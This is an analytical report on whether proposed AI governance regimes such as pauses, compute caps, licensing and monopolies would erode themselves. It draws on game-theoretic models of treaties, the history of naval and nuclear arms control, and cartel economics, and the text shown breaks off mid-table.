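# Which proposed AI governance regimes would undermine themselves

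## What makes a regime undermine itself, and how to test for it

AI governance is the attempt by governments, companies and international bodies to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns the most capable systems, which only a few companies and state projects (the frontier developers) can afford to build, and which may do serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Four proposals for these systems are common. A pause would stop developers from building more capable models, either for a fixed time or until they had met some condition. A compute cap would legally limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model or hold in one place. Licensing would forbid developers from building or releasing certain systems without prior official approval. A monopoly would leave the most advanced work to a single laboratory, which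 might be a company, a national project or an international body. In this report, a regime is any such set of rules, together with the bodies that monitor and enforce it.

Each of these regimes would impose large losses on someone powerful. Frontier developers would lose sales and perhaps their lead. Their investors have paid for data centres expecting better models to run in them, and chip makers sell the hardware that a cap would ration. The United States and China are home to the leading developers, and each has military reasons to want to be ahead. Other states may control part of the supply chain or be willing to host data centres that the larger powers have forbidden. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to run or alter, and a regulator cannot recall them afterwards. These actors have lawyers, capital and in some cases armies, and they will respond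 to a rule that hurts them. Some regimes could survive that response, but others would make it stronger the longer they ran.

### Institutions that wear themselves out

*A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) explains how a self-enforcing institution can break down without any outside event. In game theory, an institution is self-enforcing when each participant does best by complying, given that the others comply too. The paper argues that institutions slowly change things that participants treat as fixed, such as wealth, military strength or people's sense of which group they belong to. It calls these things quasi-parameters. An institution reinforces itself when the changes it causes widen the range of circumstances in which people would still do best to comply, and it undermines itself when they narrow that range.

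Their worked example is medieval Genoa. From 1096, consuls from the main clans governed the city. Peace between the clans rested on mutual deterrence, because each would have seized power if the others had been too weak to stop it. Cooperation made Genoa rich, which made control of the city more valuable, so the clans bought and fortified land, built networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults to the family. From 1154, a threat from the Emperor Frederick Barbarossa kept them united. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away, and a long civil war began in Genoa.

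Thirty years later, under pressure from the Holy Roman Emperor, the clans agreed to hire an outsider, the podestà, who came for a year with his own soldiers and received most of his pay at the end. The clans could rely on him to oppose any clan that attacked, because a clan that controlled the city would have no reason to pay him. This also worked for a while, but the clans kept arming, and eventually no podestà could keep their power balanced. Venice started in a similar position, but its clans expected one another to take up arms to defend a system that shared its gains among all of them, so growing trade gave each clan more to protect.

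The emperor's departure was an outside shock, but Greif and Laitin argue that it doesn't explain the collapse by itself, because Genoa had also faced no imperial threat before 1154 and had stayed at peace. The institution had since become less able to survive without one. The same comparison can help identify why a regime failed. If it could once have survived a shock, such as a war or a sudden technical discovery, that later destroyed it, then it had been undermining itself. The shock alone explains the failure if it would have destroyed the regime just as surely on its first day as in its tenth year.

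The decline may be hard to see. Greif and Laitin argue that people keep following an old rule after conditions have shifted, partly because the rule is their best guide to what others will do and partly because they have limited attention for small changes. Moving to a new arrangement also takes coordination, which may not happen. So the change tends to look abrupt, and a record of high compliance is rather weak evidence that a regime is sound.

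People who lose from a policy in a democracy can organise and vote against it, whereas Genoa's clans could fight. *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver 2014) describes three ways a policy can build up the opposition that later overturns it. The policy may impose losses that organised interests did not foresee when it passed. Politicians may gain by appealing to voters' dislike of losing what they have. Or people who once saw no alternative to the policy may come to see several. In AI governance, a licensing rule could turn out to delay products by a year, a candidate could blame a pause for lost jobs, or a cap could lead researchers to look for training methods that need fewer chips. Even when backlash does not reverse a policy, it weakens the policy's supporters and shapes the next round of politics, according to *Limiting Policy Backlash*.

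Together, these two accounts define a self-undermining regime as one whose own operation increases the gain from escaping it or strengthens the coalition against it. This excludes proposals that no legislature passes or no state signs, since a regime that never operates cannot undermine itself. It also excludes regimes that some actor would gain by breaking on the first day. Galvin and Thurston's *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* similarly distinguishes policies that never take hold from policies that unravel over time. Both kinds of failure count against a proposal, but a regime that would fail at the outset needs a better initial bargain, while one that would undermine itself needs a way to keep the bargain attractive as conditions change.

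### Agreements that nobody can enforce from above

Courts and police can make a company obey a rule it would like to break, but no such authority can compel states. An agreement between states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that every party finds it worthwhile to keep without a third party compelling it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) divides this requirement into two conditions. No country can gain by staying outside the treaty, and no member can gain by failing to carry it out.

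Both conditions depend on threats, and a threat deters only if the other countries would carry it out. Barrett gives the example of a strategy known in game theory as Grim, in which all countries cooperate until one defects, and then none ever cooperates again. No country can gain by departing from this plan alone. But after a defection, all the countries, including the victims, would be better off forgiving it and starting afresh, and since diplomats can talk, they probably would. A government that foresees this has less to fear from cheating. Barrett therefore also requires that the countries that must punish a defector do no worse, as a group, by punishing than by letting the matter drop.

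This limits how many countries can cooperate. In Barrett's model, a country that defects receives *b* for every country that cooperates, while a country that cooperates gives up *c* and receives *d* for every cooperator, itself included. Full cooperation among *N* countries withstands renegotiation only if *N* is no larger than (*b* + *c*)/*d*. With *b* = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4, the limit is two countries. With *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 149, it is 150, but each country then gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1. Barrett concludes that very wide cooperation holds only where the total gain from it is small. This is because when cooperation is very valuable, suspending it to punish one cheat hurts the punishers too much.

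It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Very few states can build frontier systems, which helps, but the stakes are large, which does not help in Barrett's model. Barrett also assumes identical countries that supply a shared benefit such as a healthy ozone layer, whereas states competing in AI are unequal and may want superiority for its own sake.

### Joining and complying

A state can escape a treaty's burden without breaking the treaty. Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a country must comply only with treaties it has joined, and that it can usually leave after giving notice. Willingness to join is therefore separate from willingness to comply, and a measure that increases one can reduce the other.

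A fine large enough to deter cheating can also drive honest members out. Suppose that secret cheating would bring a member an extra gain of 4, that inspectors catch half of all cheats, and that they wrongly accuse one honest member in ten. Cheating then raises the chance of a fine by 0.4, so the fine must exceed 10 to deter it. But an honest member also expects to pay a tenth of the fine through error. If membership is otherwise worth 1.5 to that member, a fine above 15 makes it better to stay out, so only fines between 10 and 15 work. If inspectors catch only three cheats in ten, the fine must exceed 20 to deter cheating, but honest members still leave above 15, so no fine works. Better detection and fewer false accusations can restore a range of workable fines, but raising the fine alone cannot.

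States may also respond to a penalty by weakening the rule it protects. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) warns that members who fear punishment will want easier obligations, and that an attempt to fix participation, compliance or ambition usually makes one of the other two worse. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases penalized countries that exceeded their emission limits by requiring them to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. But each country also had to consent to its limit for that period, and could hold out for a generous one. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals instead threatened non-members with a ban on trade in those chemicals, which members never had to carry out. Such a threat makes staying out less attractive without adding to the risks of joining.

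Barrett's earlier model has a more hopeful result, that any treaty strong enough to deter countries from leaving also deters cheating. The worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as it would outside the treaty, so a threat large enough to deter leaving is also large enough to deter cheating. This assumes that everyone can see what the others do. A developer that trains a forbidden model in secret gains a period in which its rivals still hold back, which it would not get by leaving openly. An AI regime therefore probably needs separate guarantees against leaving and cheating.

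Whoever is ahead is the hardest to persuade to join an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies tamper-resistant processors that would let rivals verify how each uses its AI chips. It treats deciding to enter an agreement as the same gamble as deciding to stay in one, except that the leader starts with better odds. It suggests that the laggard could offer concessions until the leader preferred to sign.

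### When compliance pays

Suppose an actor in an existing agreement receives *C* in each period when everyone complies. If it cheats, it receives a larger amount *D* once. The others then find out, the agreement collapses, and the actor receives *V* in each later period. The discount factor δ is the weight the actor gives to a payoff one period away compared with the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 today.

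Complying for ever is worth *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* and so on, which adds up to *C*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *D* now plus *V* in every later period, or *D* + δ*V*/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good when

*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*V*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives, as long as *D* is larger than *V*,

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *V*).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how far the cheat's payoff falls after its one good period. Suppose *C* = 3, *D* = 10 and *V* = 1 (these figures, like all those below, are only illustrative). The threshold is then 7/9, or about 0.78, and an actor that cares moderately about the future will comply.

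The calculation so far assumes that cheating brings only a brief gain, but in AI the fear is that it might win the contest. Let *w* be the probability that the cheater gains a lasting lead worth 10 per period, with 1 per period otherwise. If *w* = 0.2, the expected payoff per period after cheating is *V* = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and the threshold rises to 7/7.2, or about 0.97, so only an extremely patient actor complies. If *w* = 0.25, then *V* = 3.25, which is more than the 3 from compliance. Cheating is then better both immediately and afterwards, so no discount factor is high enough to secure compliance. *V* reaches 3 at *w* = 2/9, so a modest change in what an actor believes about its chances can make a previously secure agreement impossible to sustain.

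Shared danger makes compliance easier to sustain. Suppose that an unrestrained race exposes everyone, including the leader, to a risk of disaster that lowers each actor's payoff by 2 per period. In the last case, *V* falls from 3.25 to 1.25 and the threshold becomes 7/8.75, or 0.8, so compliance is again possible for any actor with a discount factor at least that high. The cheat must expect to share the danger, because a risk that falls only on other people doesn't change the cheat's calculation.

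Whether an actor complies also depends on the length of a period, which is roughly how long the others take to notice cheating and respond. An actor with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 has a factor of 0.81 over two years and 0.73 over three. In the first example, where the threshold was 0.78, it would comply if inspectors needed two years to find a secret project and cheat if they needed three. If everyone knows the date on which an agreement will stop mattering, nobody has a reason to comply in the last period, so nobody has a reason to comply in the period before it, and so on back to the start. An actor who is sure that somebody will soon build a system that settles the race is in a similar position.

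A regime undermines itself when its own operation raises the threshold. In the first example, an actor with a discount factor of 0.85 complies because the threshold is 0.78. Suppose that chips accumulate in its data centres during a pause, and its chance of turning a breakout into a lasting lead rises from zero to one in ten. *V* becomes 1.9, the threshold becomes 0.86, and the same actor now cheats, although its preferences haven't changed. Other terms can change too. *C* falls if the profits forgone under the rule keep growing. And if a regime prevents accidents, people may come to believe over the years that there was little danger to begin with.

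The formula is crude. It assumes a single cheat, a certain collapse and no forgiveness from the others, and Barrett doubts the last of these. If the others would soon restore the agreement, *V* and the threshold are both higher than they look. However, a model with a different structure leads to a similar conclusion. Aarne and Petrie set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. An agreement is then stable if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the first defector's chance of winning, is less than 1. If victory is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a state would need about a 74 per cent chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. If victory is worth 2, it would need about 56 per cent. They concede that most governments would rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed, and that allowing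 for this would make defection somewhat more tempting.

### The stability test

The stability test puts four questions to every proposal, with treaties and cartels supplying much of the evidence for the answers.

1. Who loses under the regime, compared with what they could expect outside it?
2. How can the losers escape?
3. Does escape pay more as the regime operates, or does the coalition against it grow?
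4. What arrangement would replace the regime?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) examines forms of AI governance for incentives to free-ride, cheat and cut corners on safety. A test of whether a regime would undermine itself needs a longer list, because a company or state that dislikes a rule can also attack the rule itself.

| Escape route | What the actor does | Who is well placed to use it |
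|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Never joins | A leader, or a state that profits from others' restraint |
| Leaving | Withdraws openly | A member whose prospects outside have improved |
| Cheating | Remains a member and breaks the rule in secret | Anyone with hidden chips or weak inspectors |
| Redesigning | Changes the method or product so that the rule no longer covers it | Developers with strong research staff |
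| Relocating | Moves work, people or hardware beyond the rule's reach | Companies with a willing host state |
| Capture | Bends the regulator's decisions in its own favour | Large firms whose expertise the regulator lacks |
| Repeal | Persuades politicians to abolish or weaken the rule | Firms, investors and voters who bear the losses |
| Coercion | Threatens those who enforce the rule | Major powers and suppliers of scarce goods |

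Strict inspection makes cheating harder but may make leaving more attractive, so closing one route does little good if another easy one remains open.

The third question separates a self-undermining regime from one that is merely burdensome. A rule can hurt a powerful company badly and still last if the company's best way out doesn't improve over time. The fourth question is needed because the end of a regime seldom returns everyone to the starting point. Greif and Laitin expect people to rebuild from what they already have, as the Genoese did when they put a podestà over their quarrelling clans. That arrangement later failed too, so the question has to be repeated for each successor until there is one that no powerful actor would gain by changing.

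The test does not measure whether a regime is desirable. Lasting dominance by one state might pass easily because nobody else would be strong enough to challenge it, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think it probably raises the gravest ethical concerns of the international options they compare. A pause that collapsed after three years would fail, but it might still have been worthwhile if researchers had used the time well.

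The answers also depend on what the actors believe, whether or not they are right. Ministers and executives have to estimate the probability of winning and the harm from shared danger, and they may disagree with one another and have reasons to misstate their views. In the example above, a government that puts its chance of a lasting lead at 25 per cent and sees no danger will break the agreement, but one that fears disaster may keep it, even if it has the same laboratories and chips.

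## Arms control treaties that held and treaties that broke

States have agreed to limit their weapons many times in the past century, but they have entered arms races far more often. Some agreements between rivals lasted for decades, while others broke down within a few years, partly because of pressures the agreements themselves created.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships and battlecruisers that they could hardly afford. President Harding invited the main naval powers to Washington. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he planned to talk patiently at first and to threaten an arms race if they would not agree. In February 1922 five countries signed a treaty limiting their capital ships, defined as warships, other than aircraft carriers, of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger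 than 8 inches. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Japan the lowest limit of the three largest navies, 60 per cent of American tonnage. Japanese strategists doubted that this would be enough to win a war in the Pacific, and many of Japan's admirals wanted 70 per cent. As compensation, the three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, so an American fleet would have to cross the ocean without a well-equipped base near Japan.

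The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which were hard to hide, so the easiest way around it was to build smaller warships. The treaty did not limit their number, although none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. Navies began building cruisers to those limits, and by 1931 they had about seventy. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) argued that the war had given European navies no reason to want such a ship, and that each now needed it because the others had it. These cruisers outgunned most aircraft carriers and were big enough to be worth a torpedo, so the designers of carriers and destroyers would have to respond, and costs would rise throughout the fleet. But this argument concerned only one class of ship. Historians now generally agree that the treaty system as a whole reduced defence spending, so the cruiser race cannot have used up all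 the savings.

Some navies also cheated. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, though the Americans could at least cite a clause that let countries add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines.

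The powers closed the cruiser gap only in 1930, when they agreed at a conference in London to limit heavy cruisers to 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The Americans also agreed to build slowly, which would leave Japan with more than 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935. The Japanese naval staff were still dissatisfied. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved, and six weeks later a gunman shot him. Over the next few years the treaty's opponents drove its supporters from positions of influence in the navy, so closing the cruiser gap had strengthened the people who wanted to leave the treaty system altogether.

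In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that every nation was entitled to equal security, which did not require equal armaments. One country's notice ended the treaty for everyone after two years, so it lapsed at the end of 1936, and a naval race followed.

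Much of the cause of the Washington Naval Treaty's collapse lay outside the treaty. In the 1920s politicians believed that cutting military budgets would bring prosperity, but in the 1930s they came to believe that military spending would. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. A Japanese government with the aims of 1934 would not have signed in 1922, so by the comparison that Greif and Laitin apply to Genoa, these outside changes explain a good deal of the collapse. But according to the Naval Institute's history, years of bargaining over ratios had also turned fleets into measures of national status. The treaty officially ranked Japan below Britain and the United States, and this ranking became harder to accept each time diplomats met to renew it.

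### From a test moratorium to a partial ban

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same while they negotiated a permanent ban. The moratorium began about seven months later, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes many hurried tests before it took effect. The moratorium covered every kind of nuclear test but had no treaty text or inspectors.

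The weapons laboratories and armed services on both sides lost out because they could go on designing weapons but could not find out whether the designs worked. Burr and Montford (2003) recount how advocates of small battlefield weapons in Washington pressed both Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing. Soviet leaders faced similar pressure. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

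Meanwhile, negotiators could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In 1960 they proposed 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By early 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven, but the Soviet Union still would not go above two or three. Soviet leaders had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver, and they resisted inspections partly because they feared inspectors would find this out, according to JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

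The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and at the end of October it exploded a bomb with an estimated yield of fifty megatons. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days of the first Soviet explosion. The Soviet series was large enough to need months of preparation, which very probably began while the moratorium was still in force.

Of the arms control agreements discussed here, the moratorium came closest to undermining itself. Each month of restraint left the laboratories with more untested designs, which made resuming tests more valuable. Any party that prepared in secret would also gain a head start over those that had kept their test sites idle. In the earlier formula, this is a rise in *D*, the one-time gain from breaking out.

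On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed a narrower treaty, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but allowed them underground, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016). The narrower ban removed the dispute over inspection, because other countries can detect an explosion in the open air from outside. It also let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground. France and China did not join, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the three original parties kept to the ban.

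Weapons testing continued underground, so the treaty did little to stop the development of new weapons, but it did deal with the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. The National Security Archive cites an American government study estimating that fallout from the earlier tests caused 11,000 additional cancer deaths in the United States alone.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, treats its members more unequally than the naval treaties did. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, these members receive a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament.

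States could avoid the limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by never signing it, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events forced it to withdraw. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea built more weapons anyway.

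The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them gave up almost nothing by joining, because they had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb. Countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea could have built one, but they would have risked losing the American promise to defend them, which was separate from the treaty.

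Membership also becomes more valuable as it spreads. A country whose neighbours have all renounced nuclear weapons has less need of them, and it knows that if it builds them, some neighbours may follow. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the treaty is self-reinforcing among its members, although this could reverse quickly if several neighbours came to doubt one another or the American guarantee. In 1996, Downs and colleagues thought the regime was weakening and blamed the falling relative cost of nuclear weapons. Since then, that cost has not produced the rush of new nuclear powers that many people feared. The five nuclear states have kept their weapons, so the promise to disarm has probably done less to hold the treaty together than American guarantees and the fear that neighbours would arm too.

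### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846, more than twice as many as the United States, but in return the United States removed missiles from Western Europe that could have struck Soviet territory within minutes.

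The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so both sides could still strike at the same range from ships and aircraft. The more serious ways around the treaty were to cheat or never join. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute. Meanwhile China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile. American officials had also complained that China was free to build missiles the treaty banned.

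The treaty had suited two rivals while they were mainly concerned with each other. As China armed, the United States gave up more each year by complying, which is a fall in *C* in the earlier formula. Unlike with the test moratorium, this growing disadvantage came mostly from a country the treaty had never covered.

### What inspectors see besides cheating

Negotiations for the INF Treaty stalled for years over inspection, as did talks on a test ban. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is scarce because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see where to attack. They think the fear that rivals will cheat in secret is an incomplete explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

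They build a model in which one state may arm and another watches it. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects the attempt with probability τ. Let *S* be everything the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and let *G* be how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than under punishment. With δ again as the discount factor, the state will comply if

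δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. On the left, *S* is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, and the bracket is the probability that a cheat will lose it. The watcher must detect a larger share of attempts if the state can build the forbidden weapon faster. With δ = 0.9, *k* = 1, *S* = 20 and *G* = 60, it must detect at least 43 per cent of attempts if arming has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, and at least 78 per cent if the chance is 30 per cent.

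Satellites and spies may provide enough detection for the two sides to agree without inspections. Otherwise, the state being watched has to open up to inspectors. If inspections reveal too much about its defences, the watcher would do better to attack or to build weapons that exploit the weaknesses. A treaty is therefore possible only if inspections can expose cheating without revealing that much. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They find that without it, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That result assumes that a cheat gets little done before the watcher can notice, which would be a generous assumption about a technology that could advance very suddenly.

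After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, mainly those of presidential palaces and of the security service that had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that inspections would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

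Between the world wars, governments could monitor battleships without inspectors, because a shipyard needs years to build one and cannot easily conceal it. They could not monitor armies and air forces this way, since factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Allied inspectors in Germany had shown that close supervision of such forces could work. Britain nevertheless refused inspection of its own forces, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France learned this, it would doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The powers therefore limited large warships but not aircraft or armies.

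A proposed Cold War freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty visit any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to the most sensitive American factories. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at only one missile production plant in each country, with a sensor that could identify a forbidden missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

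The evidence for why states refused particular inspections is persuasive, and the Soviet fear of exposure in the test ban talks fits it. The evidence for why they changed their minds is weaker. Coe and Vaynman attribute the Soviet change over INF to a new judgment that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, was changing much of Soviet foreign policy at the same time, and he may have wanted an agreement enough to accept more risk. The trade-off between transparency and security would still apply to AI data centres, where inspectors looking for forbidden training runs could also come across military work and trade secrets.

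### Treaties that require little

States keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that punishment mattered little, and that most violations came from vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or unexpected change. Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who attends school orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that orchestras don't need to rehearse. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music, and states may likewise keep most of their treaties because those treaties require little of them.

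Governments can choose easy treaties in the same way. Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent holds if a violation leads to two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the example, but deeper treaties generally need harsher punishment to hold.

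Several arms treaties are shallow by this measure. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Treaty required much more, and Downs and colleagues report that scholars regard it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems.

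The INF Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) are difficult cases for this argument, because they made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but doubt that these two were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept building the missiles was disappearing. This doubt is reasonable for START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, but weaker for the INF Treaty, since few people in 1987 expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

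A shallow treaty can still be useful. The Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout, although it did little to limit weapons development. A shallow treaty can also keep states from drifting into an arms race that none of them has yet chosen. States don't need to share one purpose for a treaty to last. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, with some supporters wanting disarmament, others stability and others an advantage over the rival.

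Better enforcement can also make a more demanding rule workable, as Downs and colleagues show with oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had them and detain it if it did not, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers then complied, although the tanks were expensive.

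### Withdrawals since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained several surviving agreements. The New START treaty of 2010 limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for inspections and data exchanges. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that Russia suspended its part in this monitoring a year after the invasion, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. President Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. He may have wanted leverage over Ukraine more than secrecy, but Coe and Vaynman's model would predict exactly this complaint from a state at war.

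On-site inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which also ended the exchanges of data, so for the treaty's last three years each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to count the other's weapons. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did so too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement in force.

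The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines lost members for a different reason. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. Russia had never joined and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay. Finland and Poland had become parties only in 2012, which suggests that the ban had always been a close decision for them. The five left because the threat from a non-member had grown, and nothing in how the convention operated seems to have made mines more attractive. Members farther from Russia had much less reason to leave.

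### Which treaties last

The limits that lasted mostly cover things outsiders can see. Other countries can detect an explosion in the atmosphere and count missile silos or battleships without entering anyone's territory. Where treaties needed inspectors, negotiators did best when they could confine inspections to a few places with few other secrets, such as a civilian nuclear plant or the gate of one missile factory. Such arrangements are harder when the parties are fighting or trying to overthrow one another.

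Whether a treaty holds also depends on what alternatives it leaves the disadvantaged party. The nuclear laboratories accepted the Partial Test Ban Treaty because they could still test underground, and many states without nuclear weapons had an ally with them for protection. The alternative must not defeat the treaty's purpose, as cruiser building nearly did in the 1920s. The test moratorium left those it disadvantaged with no alternative, and pressure to resume testing grew for as long as it lasted. Japan received a real concession in 1922 but kept the inferior rank that its admirals resented most.

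Countries that stay outside a treaty can also weaken it, though their number matters less than whether one of them is a rival that a powerful member fears. France's few early tests did not by themselves end the nuclear testing moratorium, but China's missiles made the INF Treaty steadily less attractive to the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived three nuclear-armed outsiders and North Korea, perhaps because most members do not have to plan for a war against any of them.

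This record includes only the treaties that governments were willing to sign. Governments tend to avoid commitments they expect to break, so the signed treaties were probably easier to keep than the rejected ones would have been. The record also leaves out some of the easiest bans, because nobody bothers to negotiate a ban on a weapon that no country wants. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid the problem by studying failed negotiations as well as successful ones. But a failed negotiation is evidence only of why states refused to sign, not of how long a ban on bombers would have lasted in the 1930s or what would have happened if the Soviet Union had accepted the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. A strict limit on AI may have more in common with those proposals than with most of the treaties that came into force.

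## How cartels restrict output and why many fail

A cartel is a group of producers who agree to limit output or fix prices so that all of them earn more. Its members can rarely ask a court to enforce the agreement, so they have to enforce it themselves, as states do with treaties. Cartels are also far more common than arms treaties, and economists have studied hundreds of them.

### Why a quota rewards those who break it

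Suppose four producers mine a metal at a cost of $20 a tonne, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of tonnes sold in each period. They earn the most together by selling 40 tonnes at $60, so each accepts a quota of 10 tonnes and makes $400. If one of them sells an eleventh tonne, the price falls to $59. That member gains $29 and the other three lose $10 each, so the member profits from cheating even though the group as a whole loses $1.

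A tighter quota makes cheating more tempting. With looser quotas of 14 tonnes, the price would be $44 and an extra tonne would bring only $9. This temptation exists from the first day, however, so it makes a cartel fragile but not necessarily self-undermining.

Outsiders make the problem worse over time. Suppose other companies could mine the same metal for $40 a tonne. If the four cartel members competed openly, each selling the amount that earned it the most given what the others sold, the price would be $36 and the outsiders would stay away. At the cartel's price of $60, the outsiders can make money, and after a few years they have their own mines.

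| Situation | One member sells (tonnes) | Price | It earns | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep their quotas | 10 | $60 | $400 | $400 |
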